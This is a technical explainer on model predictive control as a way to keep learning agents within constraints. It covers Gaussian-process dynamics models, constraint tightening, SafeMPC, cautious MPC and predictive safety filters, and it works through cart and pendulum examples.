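# Model predictive control as a constraint on learning agents, and its combination with posterior-sampling reinforcement learning

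## Predictive control, constraints and learned models

Model predictive control (MPC) chooses actions by planning ahead under explicit limits. At every step, a computer uses a model of the system to find the sequence of future actions with the best predicted result that stays within the limits, carries out the first action, and then plans again. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent improves its behaviour from experience by acting and observing what reward follows. An RL agent need not know in advance how its surroundings work, but it has to learn by trying actions, some of which may do damage. Combining the two methods lets the agent learn a model while the planner keeps it within the limits, but the model is least reliable at the start of learning. One way to deal with this is posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one plausible model at random and acts as if it were true.

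MPC developed in oil refineries and power plants. Qin and Badgwell (2003) explain in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* that the most profitable operating point of a process unit often lies where several constraints meet, so operators want to run the plant close to its limits without crossing them. The optimal-control theory of the 1960s generally left constraints out. Richalet and colleagues published the first description of MPC applications in 1976, but engineers at Shell Oil had been using their own version, dynamic matrix control, since 1973. In *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control*, Skogestad and Adams (2025) credit that version to Charles Cutler, who set out the method in a 1969 thesis proposal and got the chance to test it when a strike kept him inside a New Orleans refinery for three or four months. Qin and Badgwell's survey counted 4,542 industrial applications,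 1,985 of them in refining, according to the table that Rawlings reproduces in *MPC*.

Some vocabulary first. The state $x$ is whatever one must know about the system to predict its future; for a cart on a track, that is position and speed. The action $u$, which control engineers call the input, is what the controller can set, e.g. the motor's force. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state:

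$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + w_t .$$

Here $w_t$ is noise, an unpredictable disturbance. A dynamics model is a function used in place of $f$. The reward scores each step; control engineers usually use a cost $\ell$ instead, which is the negative of the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the state. An episode is one run of fixed length, after which the system returns to a starting state.

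### The planning loop

The controller measures the current state $x$ and searches for the $N$ actions $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that minimise the predicted cost over the next $N$ steps, called the horizon. It applies $u_0$ to the real system, discards the rest of the plan, then measures the new state and searches again. The measured state will differ from the predicted one because of noise and errors in the model, and replanning from the measurement gives the controller a chance to correct for both.

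Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, write the search as a constrained optimisation problem. In slightly simpler notation it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\quad & \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)+V_N(x_N)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_0=x,\\
& x_{k+1}=\hat f(x_k,u_k),\\
& g(x_k)\le 0,\\
& u_k\in\mathcal U,\\
& x_N\in\mathcal S_N .
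\end{aligned}
$$

The objective adds the cost of each planned step to a terminal cost $V_N$, which estimates the cost beyond the horizon. The plan must start from the measured state and follow the dynamics model $\hat f$, which in this basic form ignores noise. The state constraint $g(x_k)\le 0$ might, for example, keep a temperature below a limit. The input constraint $u_k\in\mathcal U$ restricts inputs to what the valves or motors can physically deliver. The final condition requires the plan to end in a terminal safe set, where a known backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

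For example, suppose a cart moves along a track with a wall at 10.5 metres, and a state constraint limits its position to at most 10. Each step lasts one second. The motor can accelerate or brake by at most 2 metres per second per second, and the cart starts at position 0 with a speed of 4 metres per second. The controller plans three steps ahead and maximises the sum of the three planned positions. Every plan must end with the cart at a standstill (the terminal safe set). The best first plan is to coast for one second and brake fully for two, which puts the cart at 4, 7 and then 8 metres. The controller applies only the coasting. The cart is then at 4 metres, still moving at 4 metres per second, and the horizon reaches one second further than before. The best plan is now to brake at 1, then 2, then 1 metre per second per second, ending at exactly 10 metres. Replanning at later steps gives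 the same braking, and the cart stops at 10 metres.

With a one-step horizon and no standstill condition, the controller accelerates at once, because a second later the cart will be at 5 metres, well inside the limit. But by then it is moving at 6 metres per second and needs 9 metres to stop. One second of full braking takes it to 10 metres, still within the limit, but another would take it to 13, past the wall. At 5 metres the cart satisfied its constraint but could no longer stop before the wall. For this reason, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, in their October 2026 review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, define safety through sets of states in which the system can remain for all future time.

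A wrong model can cause the same failure even when the controller's horizon is sensible. Suppose the brakes deliver three quarters of what the model predicts. Under the three-step controller, the cart coasts to 4 metres as before, then brakes less than planned and reaches 7.6 metres with a speed of 3.25. From there, no sequence of actions in the model keeps the cart at or below 10 metres, so the optimisation problem has no solution and the controller has no action to apply.

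Engineers often use soft constraints so that the planner can always return a plan. They replace $g(x_k)\le 0$ with $g(x_k)\le\varepsilon_k$, where $\varepsilon_k\ge 0$, and add a penalty such as $c_1\varepsilon_k+c_2\varepsilon_k^2$ to the objective. Schoellig and colleagues point out that in convex problems, where a solver can reliably find the true optimum, a large enough linear penalty reproduces the hard-constrained plan whenever one exists, so the planner plans violations only when they are unavoidable. Soft constraints do not stop the cart with weak brakes from hitting the wall. Preventing that requires accounting for model error in advance, for instance through constraint tightening, which means planning against stricter limits than the real ones.

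### Why trial and error breaks limits

A soft constraint can have the same formula as a penalty in an RL agent's reward. A planner predicts the penalty and steers away before incurring it, whereas a model-free agent, which learns which actions yield high reward without building a dynamics model, learns about the penalty by violating the constraint, typically many times. The model-free agent also has to try actions it currently rates as poor, because otherwise it would never discover that some of them are better than it estimated. Many agents do this by choosing a random action some fraction of the time, without regard to constraints.

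Even a fully trained agent will break a limit if the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty. If a metre of progress earns one point and a metre of overrun loses half a point, the best policy overruns. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is stricter because it maximises expected reward while keeping expected total cost within a budget. But the budget applies to an average, so a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten satisfies a budget of 0.1 crashes per episode.

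Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate the point on cart-pole, a standard test in which an agent pushes a cart to swing a pole upright and balance it. They restricted the cart to positions between −1 and 2.4 and trained the same model-free agent twice, once on its own and once with a filter that changed any push that risked breaking these limits. The filtered agent kept within the limits and reached high scores after fewer interactions than the unfiltered agent. However, cart-pole is a small, well-understood system, and the filter needs a dynamics model to predict where each push leads, even though the agent itself learns without one.

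Much of RL avoids the problem by training in a simulator, where violating a constraint does no harm. The results then depend on how well the simulator, which is itself a model, matches the real system. MPC also depends on its model. Reiter and colleagues describe constraint handling as inherent to MPC and hard to achieve in RL, but MPC's guarantees hold relative to a particular model. In most of the application studies they collected where a model was known, MPC performed better than RL, by under 4% in two cases and by 16% in another. RL performed better in some studies with poor models, but those studies had not tried the versions of MPC that allow for model error.

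### Fitting the dynamics from data

Model-based reinforcement learning fits the dynamics model to the agent's own experience. Each step yields one example, consisting of the state $x_t$, the action $u_t$ and the next state $x_{t+1}$. Regression on these examples gives $\hat f$. Some methods use $\hat f$ as a simulator to generate artificial experience for training a policy. Others use it to plan when the agent must choose an action, which Schoellig and colleagues note is in effect a form of MPC. Both kinds of agent typically need fewer real interactions than a model-free one.

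A single best-fitting function conceals how little the data may support it. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and update it on the data to get the posterior. The simplest useful case is Bayesian linear regression. Write the quantity to predict as $y=\theta^\top\phi(x,u)+w$, where $\phi$ is a list of features that the designer picks and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. With a Gaussian prior of mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior is again Gaussian:

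$$\Sigma^{-1}=\Sigma_0^{-1}+\frac{1}{\sigma^{2}}\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top,\qquad \mu=\Sigma\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0+\frac{1}{\sigma^{2}}\sum_i\phi_i y_i\Big).$$

For the cart with doubtful brakes, let $\theta$ be the fraction of the commanded braking that the brakes deliver, so that the change in speed over one second is $\theta u$ plus noise. Say the prior for $\theta$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. The cart first coasts for one second. Since $u=0$, the change in speed doesn't depend on $\theta$, and the posterior is the same as the prior. Then the controller brakes with $u=-1$ and measures a change of −0.75. The estimate of $\theta$ drops to about 0.78, and its standard deviation shrinks to under 0.1. No amount of coasting would have improved the estimate. In *Bayesian model predictive control*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2020) criticize controllers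 that learn passively from whatever data comes along, because the model improves only if the data happens to be informative for the task.

The doubt about $\theta$ is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. After a hundred such taps its standard deviation would be about 0.01, while that of the noise would still be 0.1. Reiter and colleagues stress that errors from a wrong model are strongly correlated over time, whereas designers usually assume that noise is independent from step to step. If the brakes are weaker than estimated, they are weaker in every second of the plan. Over four seconds of full braking, the current doubt about $\theta$ adds an uncertainty of about 0.76 metres per second to the final speed, while the noise adds only 0.2 because it partly cancels out. A planner that treated model error as independent noise would underestimate how far the cart might overshoot.

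Bayesian linear regression depends on the designer choosing the right features. A Gaussian process (GP) does away with the list of features and places a probability distribution directly on functions. Its main ingredient is a kernel $\kappa(z,z')$, which fixes how closely the function's values at two inputs $z=(x,u)$ and $z'$ should agree; usually, the nearer the inputs, the closer the agreement. Given past inputs with observed values $y$, and a prior mean of zero, the prediction at a new input $z$ has mean and variance

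$$\mu(z)=k_z^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad s^2(z)=\kappa(z,z)-k_z^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_z ,$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of past inputs and $k_z$ those between the past inputs and $z$. Near the data the subtracted term is large and the variance small; far from any data the variance climbs back to its prior level. The flexibility has a computational price. Fitting a GP takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, against linear growth for Bayesian linear regression.

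Schoellig and colleagues compared feature-based regression with a Gaussian process (GP) on a simulated car crossing bumpy ground, with noisy height measurements and one stretch that had none. Regression with the correct wave-shaped features predicted well across the gap, while the GP's uncertainty widened there, as it should. With the wrong features or badly set kernel parameters, both methods could give biased predictions with too narrow an error band, so the reported uncertainty is only as good as the assumptions behind it. They then used the GP in an MPC controller with a speed limit of 0.6. The car broke the limit when the controller planned with the mean prediction alone. Keeping the predicted speed two standard deviations below the limit reduced the violations, but the car performed worse on its task. Adding measurements from the gap let the controller recover some of the lost performance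 with the same margin and no violations.

That result comes from one simulated car, but the trade-off is typical of the field as the review describes it. The review marks ten years of sessions on learning-based control at the main control conference, which included 182 papers, 38 of them with released code. For MPC with GP models, it lists constraint satisfaction with a chosen probability among the available guarantees; for model-free RL, it lists "none intrinsic". The stronger, worst-case guarantees need error bounds that are often hard to obtain or too cautious to be practical. Keeping any guarantee valid while the model keeps changing during operation is among the challenges the review leaves open.

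### Bayesian regret

An agent that experiments in order to learn gives up some reward along the way, and Bayesian regret measures how much. In the version used by Wabersich and Zeilinger, let $V^{\theta}_{\tilde\theta}(x)$ be the expected total cost of an episode that starts in state $x$, when the true system has parameters $\theta$ and the MPC controller plans with parameters $\tilde\theta$. If the agent plans with $\theta_e$ in episode $e$, its regret over $E$ episodes is

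$$\mathrm{CR}(E)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{e=0}^{E-1}\Big(V^{\theta}_{\theta_e}(x)-V^{\theta}_{\theta}(x)\Big)\right].$$

The expectation is over starting states, the data, the agent's choices of $\theta_e$, and the true $\theta$, which the definition treats as a draw from the prior. A bound on $\mathrm{CR}(E)$ therefore limits the average loss over systems drawn from the prior, but the loss on a particular system can be much larger. If $\mathrm{CR}(E)$ grows more slowly than $E$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

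The regret compares the agent with the same soft-constrained MPC controller given the true parameters. That controller need not be the best possible policy, so an agent with low regret may only have matched a mediocre controller. The penalty on $\varepsilon_k$ enters the planning problem, but $V$ sums only the task cost $\ell$, so an agent could in principle have very low regret while regularly violating the constraints.

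## How a predictive controller respects constraints when its model is uncertain

A planner checks its constraints against predicted states, so a plan that is safe in the model can still be unsafe in the world, as with the cart's weak brakes. Optimisation makes this more likely because the best plan often runs right up to a limit, where any error in the wrong direction causes a violation.

To allow for errors in its model, the controller predicts a set of states for each future step, large enough to contain the real state, and plans so that the whole set stays within the limits. The size of the set depends on how wrong the model can be.

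### Bounding the model error

Engineers usually know part of the dynamics. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, split them into

$$f(x,u)=h(x,u)+g(x,u),$$

where $h$ is a known model, perhaps from textbook physics, and $g$ is its unknown error. A GP learns $g$ from the gaps between the next states that $h$ predicts and the ones that actually follow. No finite data set can pin down an arbitrary function at inputs nobody has tried, so they also assume that $g$ is smooth, in a sense that depends on the kernel $\kappa$. They consider weighted sums of kernels, $g(z)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\kappa(z,z_i)$, and measure their complexity by the norm

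$$\|g\|^2=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\kappa(z_i,z_j).$$

The functions with a finite norm form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). A function that swings sharply between nearby inputs needs large weights of opposite sign there, and so has a large norm. If $\|g\|\le B$ for a known number $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|g(z)-\mu_n(z)|\le\beta_n s_n(z)\ \text{ for all } z,\qquad \beta_n=B+4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_n+1+\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

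Here $\mu_n$ and $s_n$ are the GP's mean and standard deviation after $n$ observations, $\sigma$ is the scale of the measurement noise, and $\gamma_n$ is the largest information gain that $n$ observations could give. The confidence set contains the functions that stay between $\mu_n-\beta_n s_n$ and $\mu_n+\beta_n s_n$. The bound covers all inputs at once, whereas an ordinary 95% error band covers one input chosen in advance. A planner needs this stronger guarantee because it searches over many inputs and may well choose one where the model's prediction is too optimistic.

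With $B=1$, $\sigma=0.1$, $\gamma_n=5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the multiplier $\beta_n$ is about 2.2. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.001 raises it only to 2.4, but doubling $B$ instead raises it to 3.2. The multiplier therefore depends heavily on $B$, which is hard to know for an unknown function. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) note in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* that practitioners typically choose the multiplier heuristically for this reason. Koller and colleagues used a fixed value of 2 in their experiments because the theoretical value can be too cautious.

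The bounded-norm assumption also differs from the Bayesian assumption that $g$ is a draw from the GP prior. Scampicchio and colleagues point out that such draws generally lie outside the RKHS with probability one, so no finite $B$ bounds their norm. A bound proved under one assumption therefore need not hold under the other.

### Carrying the error through the plan

After one planned step the state could be anywhere in a small set, and the next prediction has to hold for every state in it. Take a system with a single number as its state:

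$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad |w_t|\le 0.05,\quad |x_t|\le 1,\quad |u_t|\le 0.5 .$$

Left alone, the state grows by 20% per step. The disturbance $w_t$ stands for everything the model leaves out, and 0.05 might come from a confidence bound like the one above. The planner predicts a nominal state $z_k$ as if there were no disturbance, with planned inputs $v_k$, so that $z_{k+1}=1.2\,z_k+v_k$. If the controller applies those inputs whatever happens, the prediction error $e_k=x_k-z_k$ follows $e_{k+1}=1.2\,e_k+w_k$. Starting from zero, it can reach

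$$0.05\,(1+1.2+\dots+1.2^{k-1})=0.25\,(1.2^k-1)$$

after $k$ steps. That is 0.05 after one step, 0.37 after five, 1.04 after nine and about 1.30 after ten.

Constraint tightening subtracts this error from the limit. The nominal state must stay within 0.95 after one step and within 0.63 after five to keep the real state within 1. After nine steps the error exceeds 1, so not even a nominal state of zero meets the tightened limit, and a ten-step planning problem has no solution from any starting point.

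But this system is easy to control. The calculation goes wrong by assuming that the controller will apply ten fixed inputs blindly, when in fact it will measure the state at every step and correct it. The planner can include the correction in its predictions by planning a feedback rule instead of a fixed input:

$$u_k=v_k-0.7\,(x_k-z_k).$$

The error now follows $e_{k+1}=0.5\,e_k+w_k$ and never exceeds $0.05/(1-0.5)=0.1$, however long the horizon, so the planner can use the limit $|z_k|\le 0.9$ at every step. The corrections take up to 0.07 of the input range, which leaves $|v_k|\le 0.43$ for the plan. Control engineers call the band around the nominal path a tube.

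### Keeping a safe plan available

A tube protects the system up to the end of the horizon, and the terminal safe set covers the time after that. In the example, let the backup controller be $u=-0.7x$. From any state within 0.6 of zero, it uses an input of at most 0.42 and brings the next state to within $0.5\times 0.6+0.05=0.35$ of zero. The interval from −0.6 to 0.6 is therefore a terminal safe set. To allow for the error of 0.1, the planner requires the nominal state to end within 0.5 of zero.

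These pieces are enough to prove recursive feasibility, the property that if a safe plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. Suppose that at some time the planner has inputs $v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}$ and nominal states $z_0,\dots,z_N$ with

$$|z_k|\le 0.9,\qquad |v_k|\le 0.43,\qquad |z_N|\le 0.5 .$$

One step later it starts from $z_1$. Shift the old plan by one step and append the backup controller's action:

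$$v_1,\ v_2,\ \dots,\ v_{N-1},\ -0.7\,z_N .$$

The states $z_1,\dots,z_N$ still satisfy the limits. The appended input is at most 0.35 in size, which is allowed. The new final state is $1.2\,z_N-0.7\,z_N=0.5\,z_N$, which is at most 0.25 in size and therefore within the terminal limit. So at least one safe plan exists at the next step, and by induction at every later step. The optimiser may find a better plan, but this one is enough for the proof. Since the real state stays within 0.1 of the nominal one, it never exceeds 1.

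In this version the planner starts from the old plan's next nominal state, so the disturbance doesn't affect whether the shifted plan is feasible. The feedback rule uses the measured state. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) uses the same argument for random disturbances, and *Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets* (2026) simply refers to "the standard shift argument".

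The proof holds only if a feasible first plan exists. From a nominal state of 0.9, full control effort brings the state to 0.65 after one step, which is still outside the terminal limit, and to 0.35 after two, which is inside it. The planner therefore needs a horizon of at least two steps from that state. A larger terminal set would also help, but it is harder to justify. In the zonotopic scheme, a large terminal set supports recursive feasibility only with high confidence and for most of the models consistent with the data. A smaller set restores a deterministic guarantee, but a plan then exists only from a smaller region of states.

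### What kind of guarantee

The example has a hard bound on the disturbance, and the constraint holds for every disturbance sequence within it. This is robust constraint satisfaction. With Gaussian noise there is no hard bound. Each step then carries some chance of pushing the state past 1, and over an unlimited run a violation is certain. Designers can instead ask for one of the following:

$$
\begin{aligned}
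\text{at each step:}\quad &\Pr(x_t\in\mathcal X)\ge 1-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } t,\\
\text{jointly over the run:}\quad &\Pr(x_t\in\mathcal X\ \text{for all } t)\ge 1-\delta,\\
\text{in expectation:}\quad &\mathbb E\Big[\textstyle\sum_t c(x_t,u_t)\Big]\le d .
\end{aligned}
$$

The conditions on probabilities are called chance constraints. The condition on expected cost is the one used in a CMDP, where $c$ is the score for violations and $d$ is the budget.

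Three controllers can each violate a constraint on an average of five steps per 100-step run and yet satisfy different forms of it. The first violates the constraint at every step of one run in twenty and never in the other runs, so it meets the joint constraint at 95%. The second violates it at five random steps of every run, so each step is within the limit with probability 95%, but no run is free of violations. The third violates it on the last five steps of every run and meets only the budget on the expected total number of violations.

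A small violation probability per step can become a large one over a whole run. A one-sided margin of two standard deviations allows a violation at 2.28% of steps. If violations were independent, about 90% of 100-step runs would contain at least one.

With a GP confidence set, $\delta$ instead bounds the probability that the true $g$ lies outside the set. If $g$ lies inside and there is no other noise, a robust planner respects the constraint at every step of every run. If $g$ lies outside, the guarantee does not apply, and repeated runs with the same model may violate the constraint in the same way. A $\delta$ of 5% therefore does not mean that one run in twenty fails.

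A controller can also guarantee feasibility more strongly than constraint satisfaction. In *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026), the planning problem stays feasible for every disturbance, by the shift argument. The state constraints, however, limit the conditional value at risk, an average over the worst outcomes. This implies only a chance constraint, so the plan may violate the state constraints with some small probability.

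### SafeMPC

Koller and colleagues put a GP confidence set, a tube, feedback and a terminal safe set together in an algorithm named SafeMPC. Its tube consists of ellipsoids. Each has a centre $p$ and a matrix $Q$ that sets its size and shape. To predict one step ahead, the algorithm

- replaces the known model $h$ by a linear approximation around the centre, which turns the ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, and shifts it by the GP mean;
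- bounds what this leaves out, coordinate by coordinate, by $\beta s+\tfrac12 L_h\,l^2+L_g\,l$, where $s$ is the GP's standard deviation at the centre, $l$ is the largest distance from the centre to a point in the ellipsoid (adjusted for feedback), $L_h$ limits how fast the slope of $h$ can change, and $L_g$ limits how fast $g$ can change;
- encloses the resulting box, and then the sum of the two shapes, in a new ellipsoid.

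Every step errs on the side of a larger set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the ellipsoids contain the real state at all steps. A linear constraint $a^\top x\le b$ holds on a whole ellipsoid if

$$a^\top p+\sqrt{a^\top Q\,a}\le b .$$

The square root is the constraint tightening. Unlike the 0.1 in the scalar example, it depends on the plan, because a route through well-explored states has smaller ellipsoids. The planner can therefore go closer to a limit in regions where it has data.

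At each step, SafeMPC searches for a $T$-step plan whose ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and whose last ellipsoid lies inside the terminal safe set, then applies the plan's first action. If it finds no such plan, it takes the next action from its previous plan and appends the backup controller to the end of that plan. It repeats this until a search succeeds. If the old plan runs out first, the backup controller takes over.

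By the theorem, a system that starts in the terminal safe set satisfies its state and input constraints at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof is by induction, using the same shift as before. Koller and colleagues do not show that the planning problem is recursively feasible, and the search for a new safe plan may fail after a model update. The old plan is still safe if the true $g$ was in the confidence set used to compute it, because that plan was safe for every function in the set.

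The theorem does not guarantee how much the agent will achieve or learn, since an agent that always used the backup controller would also satisfy it. It also rests on substantial assumptions: the true dynamics contain no random noise (only the measurements do), $B$ and the limits on slopes are known, and the backup controller works on the real system. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable safe set and controller are difficult to find for general systems.

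The algorithm was tested on a simulated pendulum of 0.15 kg and 0.5 m that had to stay near upright. Beyond a certain angle, the motor was too weak to recover it. The prior model was linear, with too low a mass and no friction. There were no explicit state constraints, so only the terminal safe set kept the pendulum from falling. That set was placed inside the region from which the backup controller can recover the real pendulum, which could be determined because the true dynamics were known. The Gaussian process started with 25 samples from inside the set.

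The agent's task was to collect informative data. In one experiment it could restart from any state, and it chose the states and actions where the GP was most uncertain, provided a plan led back to the safe set. With $T=1$ it could go only one step outside the set, and it soon stopped learning much. Longer horizons let it go farther, but they also let the ellipsoids grow. The best compromise was $T=4$. At $T=5$, only very cautious plans initially kept the final ellipsoid small enough to fit into the safe set.

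The second experiment ran for 200 steps without resets, and $T=4$ was again best. Koller and colleagues also tried planning two paths together, a safe path back and a five-step exploratory path that used approximate predictions to reduce computation. The paths had to share their first action, so the safety proof still applied. Adding the exploratory path increased the information gathered at every horizon except $T=1$. These experiments measured information gain on one small system with a hand-picked $\beta$, so they show that the algorithm can explore, but not how reliable the probability in the theorem is.

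### Why the ellipsoids grow too fast

The difficulty at $T=5$ was an early sign of a more general problem. *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues, 2024) traces it partly to the crude limits on slopes and partly to SafeMPC's assumption that the worst error can occur independently at each step, even though $g$ is one fixed function. If the system visits the same state and receives the same input twice, the prediction allows the model to overestimate $g$ the first time and underestimate it the second, although $g$ has the same value both times.

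In a variant of the scalar example, the disturbance is a constant offset of unknown sign, at most 0.05 in size, and a stronger feedback rule makes the error follow $e_{k+1}=-0.5\,e_k+w_k$. The error then never exceeds 0.05 in size and settles at 0.033 or less. A prediction that picks the worst disturbance afresh at each step lets the sign alternate, so it again gives a bound of 0.1, twice the largest possible error. Worst-case errors cancel only if the prediction accounts for what they have in common. By contrast, treating the cart's brake fault as independent noise underestimated the error, because independent random errors partly cancel.

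### Cautious MPC with Gaussian processes

Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, judged strict enclosures like these too conservative and too slow to compute. They chose cheaper approximations "at the cost of strict guarantees". Their controller also adds a GP to a known model, but it describes each future state by a Gaussian distribution with mean $p$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It then tightens a linear constraint to

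$$a^\top p\le b-\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma\,a},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$ is the number of standard deviations needed for a violation probability of $\varepsilon$. The formula is almost the same as SafeMPC's. But $Q$ describes a set that contains the state whenever $g$ lies in the confidence set, while $\Sigma$ describes an approximate distribution, and the constraint applies to each step separately.

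The approximation is necessary because a nonlinear function of a Gaussian variable is generally not Gaussian, even if the GP's prediction at any single input is. The simplest method evaluates the GP only at the predicted mean and ignores how its prediction varies across the possible states. It can overestimate or underestimate the uncertainty, depending on the sign of the correlation it leaves out. A Taylor approximation accounts for the local slope. Moment matching computes the exact mean and variance for some kernels, but the resulting Gaussian still has the wrong shape. Prajapat and colleagues add that the linearised method assumes independent GP errors at successive steps, which is the same mistake as with the cart's brakes.

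Hewing and colleagues first tried the controller on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to change its pitch angle to 30 degrees, back to zero and then to 45, without falling more than 10 degrees below the target. The controller used a violation probability of 2.28% per constraint, and its GP began without real data and learned during the run. A linear MPC with soft constraints, which ignored the uncertainty, broke the pitch limit during both upward changes. The cautious controller kept to the limit better, and its error bands matched the actual model errors well.

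They then raced miniature cars on a real track, computing a new plan every 20 milliseconds. They drove 20 laps with a poorly tuned known model, trained the GP on 325 data points from those laps, and drove another 20.

| | Known model only | With GP |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap time | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step model error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Plans computed within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

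The car with the known model hit the track boundary several times, and adding the GP removed almost all of the persistent problems in its driving line. The GP also made the predictions more accurate, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from caution. To save time, Hewing and colleagues left out feedback, tightened the constraint for only the first 20 of 30 planned steps, and used a margin of one standard deviation. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, an ellipse of that size contains the true position only about 39% of the time. The planning problem also had no terminal safe set, so the car was not guaranteed to have a safe plan at the next step.

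### What has replaced them

For guarantees, newer methods have overtaken SafeMPC's ellipsoids. Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, describe the tube by a single number, its radius $r$. Before the controller runs, they compute a feedback rule together with a way of measuring distance, called a contraction metric, under which any two trajectories approach each other at a rate $\rho$. The radius then follows

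$$\dot r=-(\rho-L)\,r+G\,\beta s(z)+E .$$

The constant $L$ bounds how much the unknown function can counteract the contraction, $G\,\beta s(z)$ comes from the GP's uncertainty along the plan, and $E$ comes from outside disturbances. This is the continuous-time counterpart of the scalar example with feedback. The radius stays bounded as long as $\rho$ exceeds $L$ and the uncertainty along the plan is bounded.

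Dubied and colleagues compared the two kinds of tube on a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. SafeMPC's ellipsoids grew exponentially, and the calculation failed after about one second of predicted flight. The contraction tube stayed bounded, which allowed a horizon of 7.5 seconds.

They also proved recursive feasibility while the GP keeps learning, which Koller and colleagues had not done. New data can invalidate the shift argument even when it reduces the uncertainty. Suppose the model error in the scalar example first lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and after an update between 0 and 0.07. The interval is narrower, but the error relative to the old prediction can now reach 0.07. The tube therefore widens from 0.1 to 0.14, and a plan that reaches 0.9 is no longer feasible. The plan remains infeasible if the prediction is moved to the middle of the new interval, because the limit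 rises to 0.93 but the same inputs now lead to 0.935.

The planner solves this by keeping the old bounds and intersecting them with the new ones. The error lies in both intervals, so it is between 0 and 0.05, and the old plan still qualifies. For a GP, the planner takes the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound at each input. It may also use any weighted combination of the old and new GP means as its nominal model, which keeps the old prediction available. If this controller has a plan at the start, then with a probability the designer chooses, it has one at every later step, satisfies its constraints at all times, and brings its nominal state to the target.

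In the test, the quadrotor flew close to the ground over a hill, where the air pushed it upwards with an unknown force. The controller started with 52 measurements, few of them near the hill. Updating the model during the flight brought the quadrotor to the terminal set 6% faster and lowered the value of the objective function by 9%, compared with the same controller without updates. One solver iteration took 89 milliseconds on a laptop, and the controller had to act every 150 milliseconds, so even two iterations took too long for real-time use. Dubied and colleagues also assumed a multiplier $\beta$ of 3 instead of deriving it, and computed the limits on the slope of $g$ from the true function. The search for a contraction metric fails for some nonlinear systems, and the method does not apply to them.

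Prajapat and colleagues address the conservatism differently, by planning against functions sampled from the GP instead of enclosing every possible state. Cautious MPC is still used in much its original form where speed and simplicity matter more than formal guarantees. For example, *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), written for chemical batch processes, tightens linear constraints using a GP's mean and variance. It also makes some of them soft, which penalizes violations but no longer guarantees that those constraints hold with the chosen probability.

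## The predictive safety filter and the trainable predictive controller

SafeMPC and cautious MPC choose the system's actions themselves. In many RL agents, a neural network instead maps each state to an action, and training adjusts the network's weights without any planning. MPC can still impose constraints on such an agent. A planner can change any action that would lead to a violation before it reaches the system. Alternatively, the MPC problem can replace the network as the policy, and RL then adjusts the problem's parameters.

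### The closest safe action

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, put a planner between agent and system and called it a predictive safety filter. At each step the agent proposes an action $a$. The filter solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\quad & \|a-u_0\|\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_0=x,\\
& x_{k+1}=\hat f(x_k,u_k),\\
& x_k\in\bar{\mathcal X}_k,\quad u_k\in\bar{\mathcal U}_k,\\
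& \mathcal E(x_k,u_k)\subseteq\bar{\mathcal E}_k,\\
& x_N\in\bar{\mathcal S}_N
\end{aligned}
$$

and applies $u_0$. The bars mark tightened limits. $\mathcal E(x,u)$ is the set of model errors that the data leave plausible at a given state and action, so the constraint on it keeps the plan away from regions where the model is too uncertain. The objective contains no task reward. The actions after $u_0$ only have to prove that the system could still reach the terminal safe set, and if they can do so after the agent's own proposal, then $u_0=a$ and the proposal goes through unchanged.

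This example uses the earlier cart, with its limit at 10 metres, a perfect model and a three-second horizon that must end with the cart at a standstill. The agent always proposes full acceleration.

| Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | Proposed (m/s²) | Applied (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | +2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +2 | −1 |
| 7.5 | 3 | +2 | −2 |
| 9.5 | 1 | +2 | −1 |
| 10 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

At 4 metres, braking at 1 is the smallest change that still lets the cart stop in time. The intervention at the start is stricter than necessary, because the track has room for some acceleration, but a cart going faster than 4 metres per second can't stop within the two seconds left in the plan. With a four-second horizon, the filter would allow an acceleration of 0.67. A short horizon is therefore safe, but it makes the filter override harmless actions.

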